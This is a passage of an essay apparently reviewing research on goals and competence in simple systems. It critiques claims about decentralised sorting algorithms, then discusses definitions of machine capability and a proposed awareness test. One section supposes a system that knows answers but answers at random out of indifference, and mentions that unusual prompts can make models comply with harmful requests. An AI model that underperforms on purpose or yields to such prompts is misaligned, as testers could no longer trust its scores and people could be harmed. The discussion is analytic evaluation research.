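- In insertion sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
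- In selection sort, a cell tries to take the leftmost place, and aims further right if a smaller number already holds that place.

The lists had 100 numbers, and the main results are averages over 100 runs.

The new versions all sorted the list. A sorted list is one of about 10^158 possible orders, so it scores about 525 bits of optimisation power for a goal that everyone knew beforehand. This is far more than the score for the 20 switches. But an ordinary sorting program scores just as highly, and few people would call it intelligent, so a high score is clearly not enough to show intelligence.

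The researchers then "froze" some cells so that they wouldn't start a swap, though others could still move them. The new bubble sort averaged zero errors with one frozen cell and 2.64 with three. All the new versions made fewer errors than the traditional ones, including when the frozen cells couldn't move at all. This is a fair test of reliability, because the goal was always sorted order and the frozen cells were real obstacles.

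More surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues noticed behaviour that nobody had asked for. The lists sometimes became less sorted before they improved, which the researchers call delayed gratification. They compared how much order a list gained after each setback with how much it had lost. On this measure, the average for bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. Insertion sort showed a similar trend, but selection sort did not. The researchers concluded that bubble sort and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet obstacles.

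The apparent delayed gratification may reflect only how order was measured, which was by counting the numbers larger than their left-hand neighbour. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, for example, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. If bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one pair in the right order, so the program seems to have gone backwards. Another measure is the number of pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The same swap reduces that total from three to two. Every swap in bubble sort reduces it by exactly one, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure the program never goes backwards and shows no delayed gratification.

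The other claim is about lists in which some cells follow one rule and some another. Cells can't detect which rule their neighbours follow, yet those with the same rule tended to cluster for a while before the sorting separated them. The researchers measured the share of neighbouring cells that had the same rule, which started at 0.5. They also ran a control in which the two groups had different labels but followed the same rule.

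| Mixture | Highest value with different rules | Highest value in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The clustering seems to be real, but the effect looks more modest when compared with the controls, which are a better baseline than 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection sort's cells end up together because they reach their places sooner. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps to sort a list, whereas the others need about 2,450 to 2,480. Similarly, people who run from a stadium to the station will arrive alongside other runners without trying to.

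The researchers tested this by using only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten copies of each, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list. The clustering lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection sort, at 0.65 and 0.70. It didn't last when they mixed bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast. The researchers accept that this supports the speed-based explanation.

They nevertheless write that the clustering may "aim for" a specific value such as 0.69. This is very close to inventing a goal after seeing the result. In another experiment, they mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards, and the three mixtures settled at about 43%, 74% and 38% sorted. Presumably none of these values was a goal. To show that 0.69 was a goal, someone would have to name it in advance, break up the clusters partway through and see whether the clustering returned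 to that value by a different route.

These claims have received little independent criticism. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, an anonymous forum poster, vladiim, relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. The objection is that the programs are no longer the familiar ones once each number moves independently, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complicated patterns. This is a good reason not to call the clustering a hidden ability of ordinary sorting programs. It applies less well to the backtracking, which the traditional versions also showed.

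Zhang and colleagues are still right that people can miss regular behaviour in a program they wrote themselves. Users of sorting programs want sorted lists and have little reason to look for clusters that form during sorting. But regular behaviour is a competence only if something counts as success at it, and the researchers give no good reason to think that clustering counts as success.

### Failing and not trying

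A low score may mislead even when the task is named. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model is capable of something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that today's language models are agents.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks every word at random could answer any question correctly, but it would almost never do so. The requirement about trying excludes coincidence. Suppose someone sorts vases by their condition, and the forgeries happen to be in worse condition than the genuine antiques. They would separate the two perfectly without trying to, so their score isn't evidence that they can detect forgeries.

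The same definition explains why a score can't distinguish inability from indifference. Suppose two systems each answer 40 yes-or-no questions. One doesn't know the answers and guesses. The other knows them all but has no interest in the test, so it also answers at random. Each would get about 20 right on average. Asking 4,000 questions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help tell the systems apart, because the definition concerns what would happen if each system tried, and neither has tried.

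When a system's goals are unknown, a low score may mean that it lacks the ability or that it isn't trying. Testers have to change the conditions, such as the reward or the instructions, to help distinguish the two. If the score then rises sharply, the system almost certainly had the ability already, provided that the change didn't teach it the answers. If the score stays low, both explanations remain possible. Repeated failures under varied conditions make inability more likely, especially if the same changes have worked on similar systems.

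Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, for example, but some unusual prompts get the models to comply. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure would underestimate what the models can do. People know why these models refuse and have some idea of how to get them to comply. If a machine's goals were unknown, they might not know why it didn't attempt a task or how to make it try.

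The definition also requires someone to say what the system is supposed to be capable of. We can use it to establish whether a machine can add or arrange switches, but we can't use it to work out what else to test. Harding and Sharadin note that some abilities, such as making new mathematical discoveries or writing beautiful poetry, may never have a good benchmark, because a benchmark fixes in advance what counts as success.

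### Awareness and moral status

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) use the same account of ability to propose a way of testing awareness. They define awareness as the abilities that let a system take in information, keep it and use it for "goal-directed action". Awareness differs from intelligence, which usually means how well a system achieves goals across many situations, and from consciousness, which concerns whether the system experiences anything. A warehouse robot could track where its boxes are and detect its own faults without feeling anything.

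They suggest five provisional dimensions of awareness: space, time, the system's own body, its own thinking and its possible actions. Testers would assess each dimension with several tasks suited to the particular system, much as animal researchers adapt a string-pulling problem to different species. The results would form a profile rather than a single score. More awareness isn't always better. In one study they describe, a swarm of robots moved boxes while researchers varied how precisely it was informed about the boxes' locations and the faults in individual robots. The swarm wasn't most efficient when it had the most detailed information of both kinds.

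Meertens and colleagues also advise testers not to assume that the individual is the right thing to test, since a swarm may have abilities that no single robot has. In the sorting study, it is likewise unclear whether any competence belongs to the numbers or to the whole list.

Assessing awareness through "goal-directed action" is practical for machines that people design for a purpose, because the designers can say what the machine needs to be aware of. When a machine's goals are unknown, this approach brings back all the earlier difficulties. A tester might conclude that the machine was unaware of something it had detected but ignored because it was irrelevant to its goals.

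A further question is whether a system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Meertens and colleagues don't offer a test for this, but they warn that people who think a machine is conscious may also start to believe they have duties towards it. They cite a survey in which about a third of participants denied that a language model could have any experience, while people who used the system more were more willing to attribute experience to it, though these results are evidence about the users and not about the model.

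Zhang and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, saying that underestimating a system's agency could lead to serious ethical lapses. This is a fair concern, but their minimal definition of a goal is too weak to support moral conclusions by itself. A thermostat can still reach its target temperature after someone opens a window, but few people think that opening the window wrongs the thermostat. An observer might establish that a machine can restore its pattern of switches and keeps track of their positions, and still not know whether it minds when someone scrambles them.
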